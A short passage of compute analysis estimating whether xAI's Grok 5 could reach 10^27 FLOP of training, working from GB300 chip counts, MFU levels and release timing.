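The dates leave just enough time for Grok 5 to be that run. Musk expected another 220,000 GB300s to be fully operational in early October 2026. If xAI had put all of them on Grok 5 immediately, it would have needed an average MFU of about 23% to reach 10^27 FLOP by the new year, roughly when pretraining has to end for a release in early February. That is twice the April level but less than half of xAI's target. The chips Musk expects in January would come too late, since a run started on 220,000 of them on January 1 would not reach 10^27 FLOP until late February, even at 40% MFU.
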